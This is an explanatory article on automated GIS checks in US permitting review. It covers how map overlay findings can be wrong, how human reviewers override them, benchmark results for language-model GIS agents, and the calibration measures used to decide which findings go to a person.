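# Human Override of Automated GIS Findings in Government Permitting, and the Records It Leaves

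## How permits are reviewed and where automated map checks come in

A permit is a government's permission to build, drill, dig or otherwise change a piece of land, and many of its conditions concern location. For example, a house may have to stand outside the floodplain, and a road may need further study if it crosses the habitat of a protected species. Agency staff used to check these conditions against paper maps, but they now commonly use a geographic information system (GIS), software that stores maps as data and can calculate with them. Some agencies have the software run the first check automatically and report a result such as "outside the floodplain".

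That answer is a *finding*, the software's result on whether a project meets one condition. The agency's own conclusion, on one condition or on the whole permit, is a *determination*, and only someone with legal authority can make it. Before anyone makes a determination, a *reviewer*, who is an agency employee, examines the findings and may *override* one by replacing its result with a different one. This step raises two practical questions. The first is whether reviewers can in fact correct the software, and the second is whether an applicant, a neighbour or a court can later find out who decided what, and on what evidence.

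### One application, from submission to signature

Suppose an ordinance bars building within 30 m of a wetland, a strip called the setback, and a landowner applies to build near one. A clerk or, increasingly, a program checks that the application is complete, including its drawings and site plan. A screening tool then compares the proposed building's outline with map data. It measures 33 m to the wetland on an older map and reports "no conflict". The file goes to a reviewer, who sees that the distance is only 26 m on a newer layer, which a machine classified from images. A site survey then measures 28 m. The reviewer changes the result to "inside the setback", and the official with authority to decide can now refuse the permit or ask the landowner to move the building.

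Applications seldom move straight from one step to the next. Sequeira, in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, describes the usual unit of work as a review cycle, in which a planner examines the application, identifies problems, sends it back for corrections and reviews the revised version. One- and two-family houses in Honolulu used to go through an average of 3.4 cycles. On larger projects, a traffic engineer, a fire marshal and a wetland specialist may each check one part, but none of them signs for the whole application. A planning director or building official usually signs, or a board if the project is contested.

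Federal agencies divide the work in much the same way. US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations, as reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, make a "Responsible Official" accountable for compliance with environmental review on an individual proposed action. Specialists supply the facts about a wetland or a species, and this official is accountable for how the agency uses them.

### NEPA and its shortest path

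The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of an action before they take it. Granting a permit or funding a project can count as an action. The Act governs only procedure, so an agency that has properly examined the harm may still approve the project.

Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) describes three levels of review. An environmental impact statement, the fullest, is for actions with reasonably foreseeable significant effects. An environmental assessment is for actions without such effects, or whose effects are of unknown significance. A categorical exclusion is for kinds of action that, on the agency's record, do not normally affect the environment significantly. In the largest public collection of NEPA documents, the task force found that 91% of energy-related federal actions used categorical exclusions.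 The collection has gaps for some key agencies, so the exact share is less certain than the finding that most actions used exclusions.

A categorical exclusion (CE) lets an action proceed with minimal documentation once the agency has determined that the category fits, but the action is still subject to NEPA, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The agency must also look for *extraordinary circumstances*, features of the case that could make a normally harmless action significant. Many of these are facts about location, such as the presence of a wetland, a floodplain or a historic site, and this is where map checks enter federal review. A finding of "no wetland nearby" can help put a project on the shortest review path, which also requires the least documentation. In the flowchart in the Council on Environmental Quality's *The NEPA Process* (2026), the box for this path reads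 "Apply CE and document, if warranted".

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversees NEPA, used to issue regulations that bound all agencies. It rescinded them in February 2025 and made the repeal final in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape* (2026), and agencies now write their own procedures under CEQ guidance. The April 2026 version of that guidance encourages agencies to adopt more categorical exclusions and contemplates modifying an action to avoid an extraordinary circumstance, according to the summary in National Law Review's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* (2026). For example, an access road might be moved away from a wetland, and the result would then depend heavily on where the map puts the wetland's edge.

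### Layers and overlay

A *GIS layer* is a set of map data on one theme, such as wetlands, floodplains or parcels, with its own source, date and accuracy. *Overlay* means laying a project's outline over a layer to see whether they meet. Many rules concern distance, so the software first widens the outline by the required distance to create a *buffer*.

Let P be the project's outline, L the shapes in the layer, and r the distance in the rule. The software reports a conflict if the buffer of width r around P touches any part of L, which happens exactly when the shortest distance from P to L is at most r. In the invented case, r is 30 m. With P and r unchanged, the distance is 33 m on the older map, so the tool reports no conflict, but 26 m on the newer layer, where it would report one.

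EPA's NEPAssist, a free web tool, runs automated map checks for federal reviews. The user draws a point, line, rectangle or area on a map, sets a buffer and receives a list of questions with "yes" or "no" answers (EPA, 2024). The default buffer is half a mile for points and lines but zero for rectangles and areas. Two people who enter the same site, one as a point and one as an outline, can therefore get different answers unless they set the buffer themselves. EPA tells users to cite the underlying dataset, not the tool, because the agency keeps updating the map layers.

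DNREC's *NEPAssist Report*, from Delaware's environment department, shows the tool's results from July 2024 for a single point with a half-mile buffer. Of the 42 questions, 35 came back "no" and six "yes", including those for a stream, an impaired stream and a property on the National Register of Historic Places. The wetlands question came back "Available Online", so the user had to look up the answer. Agencies that rely on the tool know that it is a starting point. Vermont Agency of Commerce & Community Development's *How to Make a NEPAssist Report* says the tool can be used for the first steps of a study of hazardous tanks, but that meeting the requirement takes additional information.

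### The federal push since 2025

This kind of map screening predates the current drive to automate permitting, which took its present federal form on 15 April 2025, when President Trump signed the memorandum *Updating Permitting Technology for the 21st Century*. It directs agencies to make "maximum use of technology" in environmental review and permitting, and to speed up processing "with little to no impact on quality of review". It also aims to create a readily available store of information that may matter if a court reviews a permit. The memorandum gave CEQ 15 days to set up a Permitting Innovation Center, which designs and tests prototype tools, and 45 days to write an action plan.

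The plan followed in May 2025. Its core, Council on Environmental Quality's *Minimum Functional Requirements and Implementation Paths*, sets out ten capabilities for agencies to build:

1. data standards
2. sharing of application data
3. automated project screening
4. public access to the screening criteria
5. case management tools
6. integrated GIS analysis
7. better document management
8. automated analysis of public comments
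9. management of the administrative record (the material before the agency when it decided, on which a US court reviews the decision)
10. common services across agencies

The plan sets out a path for each capability from "foundational" to "leading-edge". For GIS analysis, the lowest level is an office where expert users keep their own collections of layers, and the highest is a shared set of layers that feeds automated tools. Automated screening checks project data against pre-defined layers and decision logic, so that staff can quickly tell whether an exclusion applies. The plan also calls for agencies to publish that logic and an inventory of the layers. For the administrative record, the lowest level is staff filing PDFs by hand, and the highest is decision tools that generate the material automatically. Such a record will show what the reviewer did only if the tools are designed to record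 it.

The Council on Environmental Quality's (CEQ) *Updating Permitting Technology for the 21st Century* cites the US Fish and Wildlife Service's Information for Planning and Consultation system as a working model. The system uses "determination keys", structured series of questions that establish whether a project qualifies for a consultation outcome the service has already approved. CEQ suggests that similar systems could answer some questions through map queries and store a decision record. It considers them particularly useful for simpler reviews, such as exclusions, where the agency has defined in advance what staff must analyse.

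CEQ launched its own prototype, CE Works, on 29 January 2026, according to Construction Dive. The White House's *CEQ Demos Tech to Speed Up Federal Environmental Reviews* says staff use it to choose the right categorical exclusion, work with agency specialists, send the determination for approval and produce a record the agency can publish. The announcement describes no map screening. The pilot began at the Bureau of Land Management's office in Moab, Utah, with more agencies to follow.

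PermitAI is a larger project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a Department of Energy lab. PNNL's *PermitAI* page describes a data platform of past environmental reviews and a set of AI modules that search them, sort public comments, help draft new reviews and suggest exclusions that might apply. More than 700 people have tested its search tools, and PNNL's *PermitAI* presentation claims efficiency gains of around 50% in research. The gain in writing looks smaller, since 19 experts judged that coding agents could cut the drafting time for a section of an impact statement by up to about 15%. Both figures are the project's own and concern time.

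PermitAI added maps after text. ExecutiveGov's *PNNL PermitAI Releases 2 Environmental Review Data Tools* reports that the newest edition of PermitAI's document collection adds more than 630,000 map images. The second release, PermitAI's *NEPA MCP Toolkit*, lets a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) query government data directly. It has 23 connections, including ones to the federal flood maps and NEPAssist, and can combine up to 32 layers in one map. Each map comes with a count of the layers that returned empty and the layers that failed. These counts are useful because a wetland layer that failed to load looks the same on screen as an absence of wetlands.

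### Cities, and the United Kingdom

City governments complain about incomplete applications, and they have mostly automated checks for missing documents and departures from the code rather than map checks.

Honolulu is the furthest along. Its tool, CivCheck, checks building applications against local codes and guides applicants through corrections before a planner sees the file. The city reports that the number of review cycles for small residential projects fell from 3.4 to 1.4. Sequeira cites figures from the city and the vendor showing 7.7 corrections per application and 32.5 days in the process with the tool, compared with 23.5 corrections and 73 days without it. The tool may not explain all of these differences, because better-prepared applicants may have been more likely to use it and Honolulu replaced its whole permitting platform in the same overhaul. Seattle has also tested CivCheck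 but had not fully adopted it as of June 2026.

In March 2026, Denver's council approved a five-year contract worth about $4.6 million for a platform called AI Guided Plan Review. Only about 37% of applications there pass on the first round, and the city wants 80%. Flor Alvidrez, the only member to vote against the contract, said local architects and developers doubted that AI could handle complex zoning codes and site-specific conditions. Los Angeles has also recently launched an AI tool for housing permits. Louisville's pilot is the only one of the three that uses GIS data, which it combines with property information and local requirements to flag gaps in applications. A small group of builders is testing it, and it is not yet open to the public.

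In the United Kingdom, the work starts earlier, with the data. In June, Saran (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Summit* on plans to use AI and computer vision to rework the planning system so that it provides data in a consistent format.

More American cities will probably follow, because a new federal housing law sets aside $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting. So far, though, many more of the local cases involve document checks than map checks.

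### Three kinds of tool

These systems, all called "AI permitting," can go wrong in quite different ways, so a reviewer who wants to correct one needs to know which kind it is.

*Fixed-rule map screening* applies a human-written rule to an existing map layer. It doesn't require AI. NEPAssist and North Carolina's ATLAS both work this way. In ATLAS, the user draws a study area, applies a buffer, selects layers and builds a report, according to NCDOT's *A Guide to the ATLAS Screening Tool*. The same outline, layer and rule always give the same answer, so a reviewer who doubts it can repeat the calculation and check each input.

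*Machine-learned map layers* change the data. A model trained on examples classifies parts of an image as wetland, or traces the shapes on an old map, and its output becomes a layer. *Digitizing Historic NEPA Layers Using GeoAI*, by Bernat at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, presents work on tracing maps from past reviews. The overlay afterwards is ordinary geometry. In the invented case, the 26 m comes from such a layer. It looks as firm as the 33 m from the older map, but it depends on where a model drew the wetland's edge.

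*Language models* read plans and reports or write findings in prose. PermitAI's chat and drafting tools are examples. Such tools can miss a note on a drawing or write a confident sentence that the source does not support. City tools that check applications against codes do a similar job on documents, though vendors may use different techniques.

| System | Works mainly on | GIS data |
|---|---|---|
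| NEPAssist | Map layers | Yes |
| NEPA MCP Toolkit | Map layers and regulatory data | Yes |
| Louisville pilot | Applications and property information | Yes |
| PermitAI chat and drafting tools | Past reviews and drafts | Through the toolkit, when drafting |
| CE Works | Steps and records of an exclusion | None described |
| CivCheck (Honolulu) | Building applications | None described |
| AI Guided Plan Review (Denver) | Building applications | None described |

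These kinds of checks can also be combined. With the toolkit, a language model can run a fixed-rule query on a map layer, which may itself be the product of machine learning, and summarize the result in a paragraph. The reviewer then reads one fluent finding, in which an error could have come from the map layer, the query or the summary.

The suppliers agree that responsibility stays with human reviewers. The laboratory says that its tools support expert review and do not replace it, and the toolkit's documentation states that its results are not a legal or agency determination. Cyrus Symoom, co-chief executive of the company that owns CivCheck, told Sequeira that if the tool makes a mistake, it is up to the planner to vet the information. Honolulu's permitting director, Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, likewise leaves grey areas to planners, who know when a site is unusual or when a proposal that meets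 the rules on paper could still harm the neighbourhood. All of this assumes that planners have enough time and evidence to disagree with the tool.

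## What an automated GIS finding claims and how it can be wrong

A planner who doubts a finding has to know which part of it to doubt. In the invented case, "no conflict" looks like a single statement, but it depends on four claims:

1. The project outline shows where the landowner will actually build.
2. The wetland layer shows the wetlands that exist, with their edges in the right place.
3. The software has measured the distance between the two correctly.
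4. The rule in the software matches the rule in the ordinance.

The finding is correct if all four are true, but it can still be correct if one is false. For example, if the limit is 30 m and a map misplaces a wetland by 10 m, the error won't affect the finding for a house 300 m away, but it can change the finding for a house 33 m away.

Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81% when the errors are independent, and between 80% and 95% when they are not.

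### The chain in the federal data standard

Part of CEQ's published data standard for permitting systems breaks a map check down in much the same way. CEQ's *Description of Entities and Their Properties* uses the term *decision element* for a condition that starts a review process or determines which branch the process follows. The table shows the fields that matter most for a map check, filled in for the invented setback.

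| Field | What it holds | Entry for the invented setback |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reference | Citation of the rule | The ordinance's setback clause |
| Measure | The kind of thing measured | Distance from building to wetland, in metres |
| Threshold | The number that triggers the condition | 30 |
| Spatial indicator | Whether the condition is a spatial relationship | Yes |
| Intersect | Whether a simple overlap settles it, as with a floodplain | No, because distance matters |
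| Spatial reference | A pointer to the screening data | A query to the older wetland map |
| Evaluation method | How the software matches the response to the condition, and the possible results | "Conflict" at 30 m or less, otherwise "no conflict" |

The finding is the response for a particular project. A separate record, the *decision payload*, holds a text description of that response and the project's data. The project outline has its own record as GIS data, with fields for its source, creator, extent and coordinate system.

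The name "spatial reference" is confusing because GIS specialists normally use it for the coordinate system, but in a decision element it means the pointer to the data.

An agency could follow the standard and still leave a reviewer unable to check a finding. CEQ suggests requiring only four of the element's fields: the identifier, the description, the spatial indicator and the evaluation method. The threshold and the pointer to the layer can be left empty. There is no separate field for the threshold's unit, so "30" could mean metres or feet unless someone records the unit elsewhere. There is also no field for a layer's positional accuracy, although agencies may add their own fields and CEQ expects their map data to comply with existing federal standards.

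### Where the building is

The project outline usually starts as a drawing that someone has to place on the map. If the drawing is only an image, they have to *georeference* it, which means matching points in the image to real coordinates.

Bernat's team at the national laboratory tested AI on maps from past environmental reviews by comparing its output with human annotations. The software traced filled shapes with 92% accuracy and found the project's general location in 112 of 118 cases, but it georeferenced only 353 of 669 maps correctly, or about 53%. Software can therefore trace a project's shape accurately and still put it in the wrong place.

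These maps were old and sometimes blurry, and Bernat does not state how close a result had to be to count as correct. An applicant who submits surveyed coordinates avoids the problem, but an agency still faces it when it screens a new project against outlines of earlier projects taken from such documents.

### What a margin of 3 m is worth

Even a well-placed outline has some positional error, and so does the edge of the wetland. Mapmakers usually report this as a *root mean square error* (RMSE). They measure how far a sample of mapped points lies from the true positions, square those distances, average the squares and take the square root.

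The Federal Geographic Data Committee sets mapping standards for US agencies. Its *Wetlands Mapping Standard* (2009) requires a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of at most 5 m for most wetlands outside Alaska, and 15 m for deep water in lakes and estuaries. The standard applies to new maps, so it doesn't show how accurate an older map is. The Minnesota Department of Natural Resources' *National Wetland Inventory Frequently Asked Questions* estimates an RMSE of about 3 m for the state's updated wetland inventory, which means 95% of well-defined wetland boundaries should fall within about 5.9 m of their true location. The department adds that wetlands rarely have well-defined boundaries, and that the apparent edge can move with the season.

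Now take the invented case. Suppose the wetland edge has a standard error of 5 m and the building outline 2 m, and that the two errors are independent and follow a normal curve. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(5² + 2²) = √29 ≈ 5.4 m

The mapped distance is 3 m above the 30 m limit, or about 0.56 standard errors (3 / 5.4). About 29% of a normal curve lies beyond that point on one side, so if the reviewer knows nothing else about the site, there is about a 29% chance that the true distance is under 30 m. The tool still reports "no conflict", as it would for a house half a kilometre away.

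The result depends on both the quality of the map and the size of the margin:

| Error of the wetland edge | Combined with 2 m for the building | Chance of a true distance under 30 m if the map shows 33 m | The same if the map shows 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3.6 m | 20% | under 0.01% |
| 5 m | 5.4 m | 29% | 0.3% |
| 10 m | 10.2 m | 38% | 7% |

The newer layer in the invented case gives 26 m. With the same 5.4 m of combined error, the chance that the house is too close would be about 77%, though a machine-classified edge may well have a different error. The site survey leaves far less doubt. If its 28 m has a standard error of 1 m, the chance that the true distance is 30 m or more is only about 2%.

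Real sites depart from this simple calculation in both directions. A published RMSE may combine east–west and north–south error. If the 5 m does, the error along a single line is only about 3.5 m, and the 29% falls to about 23%. The errors may also be related. If someone traced the house and the wetland from the same photograph, a shift in the photograph moves both and leaves the distance between them almost unchanged.

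The irregular shape of a wetland has the opposite effect. The calculation uses only the point on the edge that is nearest on the map, but the setback runs from whichever point is nearest on the ground, which may be on another stretch of the edge that bulges towards the house. So if the 5 m is right for that edge, 29% is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Small wetlands and old photographs

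The map may also omit a second wetland closer to the house, in which case the mapped distance of 33 m is irrelevant.

The usual reason is scale. The main US wetland map is the National Wetlands Inventory, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service began in the 1970s. The Service's *National Standards and Quality Components for Wetlands, Deepwater and Related Habitat Mapping* (2004) describes how the source photographs limited what mapmakers could draw. With the earliest photographs, at a scale of 1:80,000, the smallest wetlands they aimed to map consistently were 3 to 5 acres. Better photographs in the 1980s reduced this size to between 1 and 3 acres. The FGDC standard now sets it at half an acre, roughly a square with 45 m sides, and exempts wetlands that appear as strips less than 15 feet wide.

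Enlarging a digital map adds no detail. On the inventory's standard 1:24,000 sheet, the 30 m setback is 1.25 mm wide. Some shapes in the data also don't trace a wetland's edge. Early mapmakers marked small wetlands as points, and the service converted each point into a 0.1-acre shape for its database. If the shape is a circle, its radius is about 11 m. A tool that measures to the edge of such a shape is not measuring to the wetland's observed boundary.

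*National Wetlands Inventory (NWI) Accuracy in North Carolina* (Gale, 2021) compared the inventory with wetlands that specialists had marked out in the field between 2001 and 2019. The comparison covered about 103,000 acres and 4,655 wetlands. In the state's central and western regions, more than 90% of the wetlands found in the field were smaller than half an acre.

Gale converted both maps to a grid and compared them pixel by pixel. She reported *producer's accuracy*, the share of real wetland that the map shows, and *user's accuracy*, the share of mapped wetland that is real. For wetlands of up to an acre, producer's accuracy was 8% to 29%, depending on the size class, so the map missed at least 71% of this wetland area. For larger wetlands the figure was 52%.

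These figures do not necessarily conflict with the FGDC standard, which requires a producer's accuracy of 98%, because the two measure different things. The standard measures whether the mapmaker correctly identified what was visible in the image, and only for wetlands of at least half an acre, while Gale measured whether the map matched the ground. Most of the North Carolina mapping also predates the standard. In addition, a pixel comparison penalises small wetlands, because a shift of a few metres can move a narrow one entirely off its true position.

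The share of "no conflict" findings that are wrong can be far lower than 71%, because most land is not wetland. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 spots are small wetlands, and that the map shows 10 of them and marks no dry spots as wetland. Of the 990 spots that look dry on the map, 40 are wet, or about 4%. That error rate may be tolerable for a first look at possible sites, but much less so for a permit in a valley known for its seeps.

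The age of the maps adds further error. Gale found the inventory in North Carolina largely unchanged from maps based on photographs from the 1980s and 1990s, and no one has a mandate to update it. Under the FGDC standard, a habitat change after the image date is not an error, so a map can fully meet the standard and still be wrong about the land today.

The date in an agency's system may not show how old the underlying imagery is. CEQ's GIS fields define "Date of Creation" as the date the data was retrieved and "Last Updated" as the date it was finalized. Gale downloaded her copy of the inventory in June 2020, so its creation date would be 2020, decades after most of the photography. The Fish and Wildlife Service has a better rule for its printed maps, which carry the date of the oldest image when the images span several years.

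### Wrong labels and blank spaces

Maps also show wetlands where there are none. User's accuracy for Gale's larger wetlands was 62%, meaning that 38% of the area mapped as wetland was not wetland in the field. User's accuracy for the smaller size classes was between 68% and 85%. The Fish and Wildlife Service explains that some types of wetland are hard to see from above, particularly drier ones and those under dense forest.

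A map can also identify a wetland correctly but give it the wrong type, which matters if an ordinance protects only certain types. Minnesota's updated inventory is about 90% accurate at identifying wetlands but only about 75% accurate at classifying their type, or about 80% if the most easily confused classes are merged.

Statewide totals can hide these errors, so they don't show whether the inventory is right about a single parcel. Gale estimated that North Carolina has 3.98 million acres of wetland, only about 60,000 acres (1.5%) more than the inventory shows. But the inventory drastically understated wetland area in the mountains and greatly overstated it in the central Piedmont, and these errors partly cancelled out.

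False conflicts are also more likely to be corrected, because the applicant has every reason to contest them and may pay for a survey to disprove them. A false "no conflict" suits the applicant, so it will often stand unless a reviewer or neighbour notices the mistake.

The hardest error to notice is a wetland missing from the map. The inventory's older maps labelled unmapped land "upland". The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service later dropped the label, and such land now counts as upland by default. A blank area may mean that an analyst looked and found no wetland, that the wetland was too small to draw, or that the service does not map that type. The service's *Wetlands Data Limitations, Exclusions and Precautions* lists seagrass beds, some reefs and certain farmed wetlands among the exclusions.

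The PermitAI toolkit counts failed layers, which reveals when a result is blank because a query failed. But an empty result can't show whether the original mapmakers would have drawn a small wetland if there had been one.

### Coordinates and rules

The software can get the distance wrong even when the outline and the layer are both perfect. Each layer uses a *coordinate system*, a way of assigning numbers to places on a curved Earth. Two layers in different systems don't line up until the software converts one of them, and some systems are unsuitable for measuring distance.

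The projection behind many web maps, for instance, stretches distances more the farther a place is from the equator. At 45 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Minneapolis, a house 24 m away would measure as 34 m away if the software measured directly on the flat map, and it would pass a 30 m setback that it actually violates. The FGDC standard avoids a mix of systems by requiring mapmakers to convert their data to a single projection before they submit it. That projection preserves areas but not exact distances, though the difference over 30 m is small.

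A reviewer can look up the coordinate system of each layer. An error in the encoded rule can be harder to find, since the output looks the same whether or not the rule matches the ordinance. A programmer could encode the invented setback incorrectly in several ways. If the programmer sets the "intersect" field to yes, the software checks only for overlap, and a house 1 m from the wetland passes. If the threshold is 30 but the data are in feet, a house 15 m (49 feet) away passes too. The software might also measure from the centre of the building when the ordinance means the nearest wall or the deck.

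Default settings can have the same effect even when no one has written a false rule. If a user draws the invented building as an area in NEPAssist and accepts the default buffer of zero, the tool checks whether the building stands *in* a wetland, which isn't what the ordinance regulates.

A misencoded rule, such as a wrong threshold, affects every application that goes through the tool, always in the same direction, while a map error, such as a misplaced wetland edge, affects only the parcels around it. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may attribute each odd result to the site rather than to the rule.

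### Maps that are evidence and maps that are law

Some GIS layers are right when they match a legally adopted map, rather than the ground. When a city adopts a zoning map as part of its ordinance, the line on that map determines which zone a parcel is in, so a survey of the land cannot show that the line is in the wrong place. The digital layer can still be wrong if someone traced the adopted map badly or missed an amendment.

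Wetland inventories are evidence, not legal determinations. The Fish and Wildlife Service tells users not to read its data as showing the presence, absence or extent of wetlands covered by any federal, state, tribal or local law. It maps wetlands by a biological definition, which may differ from the Clean Water Act's regulatory definition. Minnesota's department says its inventory "has no legal or regulatory status". FGDC's *Final Draft Wetlands Mapping Standard* (2009) excludes legal and regulatory analysis from its purposes.

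Federal regulators establish wetland boundaries in the field, using what Gage, Cooper and Lichvar (2019) call the three-factor method. Gage and colleagues compared these boundaries with the inventory in 1,751 areas and deliberately treated neither as the truth. That is sensible, because two maps that define wetlands differently can disagree even if both are well made.

The invented ordinance bars building within 30 m of "a wetland", so the older map, the newer layer and the survey are all evidence of where the wetland is. The survey is the best of the three, and its 28 m is too close. If the ordinance instead protected only wetlands "as shown on the official map", and the older map were the official one, the house would comply at 33 m. The survey would then be irrelevant unless someone used whatever procedure exists for changing the map. The 5 m error in the wetland's edge would also be irrelevant,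 but the 2 m error in the building's position would still matter.

Some layers can be either evidence or legally decisive, depending on the question. A flood map is an estimate of where water will go, so it is evidence of whether a basement will flood. But when a rule applies to the zone drawn on the map, the zone's boundary determines whether a site falls under the rule. A parcel layer is usually only a picture of boundaries that deeds and surveys have fixed, even if it looks authoritative. CEQ's fields sort layers by use, as project data, analysis data or base maps, so a reviewer still has to read the rule to find out whether a layer has legal force.

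### When a language model runs the check

In a fixed-rule tool, a person chooses the coordinate system, the steps and the rule in advance, so a reviewer can check them once. A language-model agent plans its own steps and runs them in GIS software, so it can make different choices for each request.

*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such agents on 349 tasks. The researchers adapted the tasks from questions that working analysts had posted on an online forum, changing the places and data so that the agents could not find a published answer. One task, which resembles permit screening, was to draw a 400 m buffer around each census tract in New York City and calculate how much of that buffer parks cover. Every agent had the same 128 GIS functions and could make at most 50 calls per task. The researchers compared each output file with a reference answer, within small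 tolerances. Another model, Claude Fable 5, generated the reference solutions, and three GIS experts traced them by hand.

The best agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 32.7% of the tasks. The average was 23.8%, and the lowest score was 12.3%. The best agent scored 38.3% on tasks that combine layers through buffers and overlaps, the family closest to permit screening.

Many of the failures were near misses. The best agent scored 0.66 on a separate measure, from 0 to 1, of how close the output came to the right answer. Whether a near miss is harmless depends on the use. An error of 4 m hardly matters on a regional map, but it changes the finding for a house at 33 m.

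The failures were seldom obvious. Only 2.9% of the best agent's calls to the GIS software returned an error. Pothuri and colleagues classified 1,381 failed runs and found that 28.3% lacked a necessary step, 18.4% had steps in the wrong order, and only 7.8% had a wrong parameter or formula. A reviewer who sees only the final map is unlikely to notice that the agent skipped a step.

The researchers had also marked in advance the traps that catch human analysts. Faulty shapes in the data, such as overlapping or invalid polygons, seem to matter a great deal. The success rate on tasks with this trap was 15.2%, compared with about 28% on all other tasks, as calculated from the published totals. They also rank coordinate systems among the most damaging traps, but the evidence for that is weaker. The success rate on those tasks was 22.0%, compared with about 28% on the rest, and the researchers traced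 only 2.8% of failed runs to a coordinate problem. Coordinate problems may also have caused some of the 14.1% of failures in which the agent took every required step and still got a wrong answer for no visible reason.

These scores don't transfer directly to permitting. The reference solutions averaged 11.7 steps, while a setback check needs only a few, so an agent should do better on it. The agents were also tested in July 2026, with one attempt per task, and stronger models are now available. But the test does show that an agent can run real GIS software without errors and still produce a wrong map, which is reason enough to keep a list of its steps.

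Another approach is to limit what the model decides. *A Topology-Guided GeoAI Agentic Framework for Urban Flood Screening* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks low-lying basins by flood priority. Ordinary code does all the measuring. The language model chooses one setting from a prepared table, drafts recommendations and checks them against the computed evidence. A user can revise the setting, the ranking weights or the text.

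That one setting determines how deep a hollow must be to count as a basin. In College Park, Maryland, the options would have left anywhere from 3 to 207 basins. The model set the depth at about half a metre, which reduced 278 raw low points to 70 basins.

Tao and colleagues checked the result with a second, standard method, which sends the water in each grid cell to one of its eight neighbours. In College Park, 77% of the basins' lowest points were also places where water collects under this method. Agreement ranged from 61% to 83% in four other cities in Maryland and Virginia. Most of the disagreement in College Park came from flat ground, where the two methods define a low point differently.

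The 77% figure measures agreement between the two methods, not the tool's accuracy. Both methods used the same elevation grid, so if the grid is wrong they can agree on a wrong answer, and the researchers had no records of actual floods to compare with. The agreement supports the third claim in the chain, that the software did the spatial analysis properly, but doesn't test the second, that the layer is right.

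The tool handles missing data more carefully than most maps do. If a basin has no value for slope, exposure or poverty, the tool enters a neutral 0.5, and the report notes the substitution. The value still affects the ranking, but a reviewer can see that it is a placeholder. In College Park, the search found no active stream gauge, and the report lists this as a verified empty result, which a reader can distinguish from a failed search.

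## When low confidence or conflicting sources should send a finding to a person

Rechecking every finding would take up most of the time the software saves, so an agency needs a rule for which findings to check. *Referral* is the rule or act that sends a finding to a reviewer instead of letting it pass. It often depends on a *confidence score*, the software's numerical estimate of how likely a finding is to be right. It can also depend on *source conflict*, where two or more layers, documents or observations support different findings on the same condition.

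### Where confidence scores come from

A fixed-rule overlay reports a result without a confidence score. Running the check again shows that the software is consistent but not that the map is right. Getting a score requires modeling the map error. The earlier calculation did this for the invented case and put the chance of a wrong finding at about 29%, so the "no conflict" finding would have a score of about 71%. That score accounts only for position errors, so a wetland missing from the map or a wrong threshold in the software would not lower it.

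A machine-learned image classifier typically scores each pixel for each class, such as wetland or dry land, but the finished map layer often keeps only the class with the highest score. An agency that wants the scores has to ask for them along with the layer. A finding depends on where the whole nearby boundary between classes lies, so a 90% score for one pixel doesn't mean the finding has a 90% chance of being right.

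*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares several ways to produce a confidence score for a language model's answer. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token, but none of these is the probability that the whole answer is correct. A developer can average the token probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence, use a second model call to grade the answer, or train a small scorer on answers already marked right or wrong.

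### What makes a score usable

*Calibration* is how closely a tool's confidence scores match how often its findings are correct. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90% of the findings it scores at 90% are correct.

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. An analyst groups the findings into bands by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct findings in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of findings in its band. Suppose a tool scores 600 findings at 95%, of which 570 are right, and another 400 at 85%, of which 300 are right. The first band has no gap. The second has a gap of 10 percentage points and holds 40% of the findings, so the expected calibration error is 0.4 × 10, or 4 percentage points.

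The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each finding's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 if the finding is right and 0 if it is wrong. A finding with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a lower Brier score is better. Unlike the expected calibration error, the Brier score doesn't depend on how the analyst draws the bands.

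Good calibration isn't enough to decide which findings to refer to a person. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the accuracy rate has zero calibration error. A tool that is right 95% of the time could meet that standard by scoring every finding at 95%, but a threshold would then refer either all of its findings or none. The scores also have to rank wrong findings below right ones. Analysts measure this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

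Alves and Vermeersch found this split in a small language model with two billion parameters. The model's stated confidence had a low calibration error of 0.07 but ranked answers almost at random. It took only eight values across 10,705 answers. With a cutoff of 50%, nearly every answer passed, and 82% of those that passed were right, compared with 80% of all answers. A scorer trained on the model's internal state had a much higher calibration error, 0.22, but ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of about 0.88. At the same cutoff, 95% of the answers it passed were right, and it passed 76% of all the right answers.

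Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. An agency with enough checked findings can adjust the scores to match the success rates it has observed. But an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order won't make them any better at separating right findings from wrong ones. About 98% of the test answers for the trained scorer came from one set of reading questions, and the scorer did only modestly well on unfamiliar datasets, so a city could not assume that a scorer trained on another city's permits would work.

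### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Vendors can get a stated confidence score from almost any language model by prompting for one, so permit offices will probably see this kind of score most often. These scores are usually too high. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

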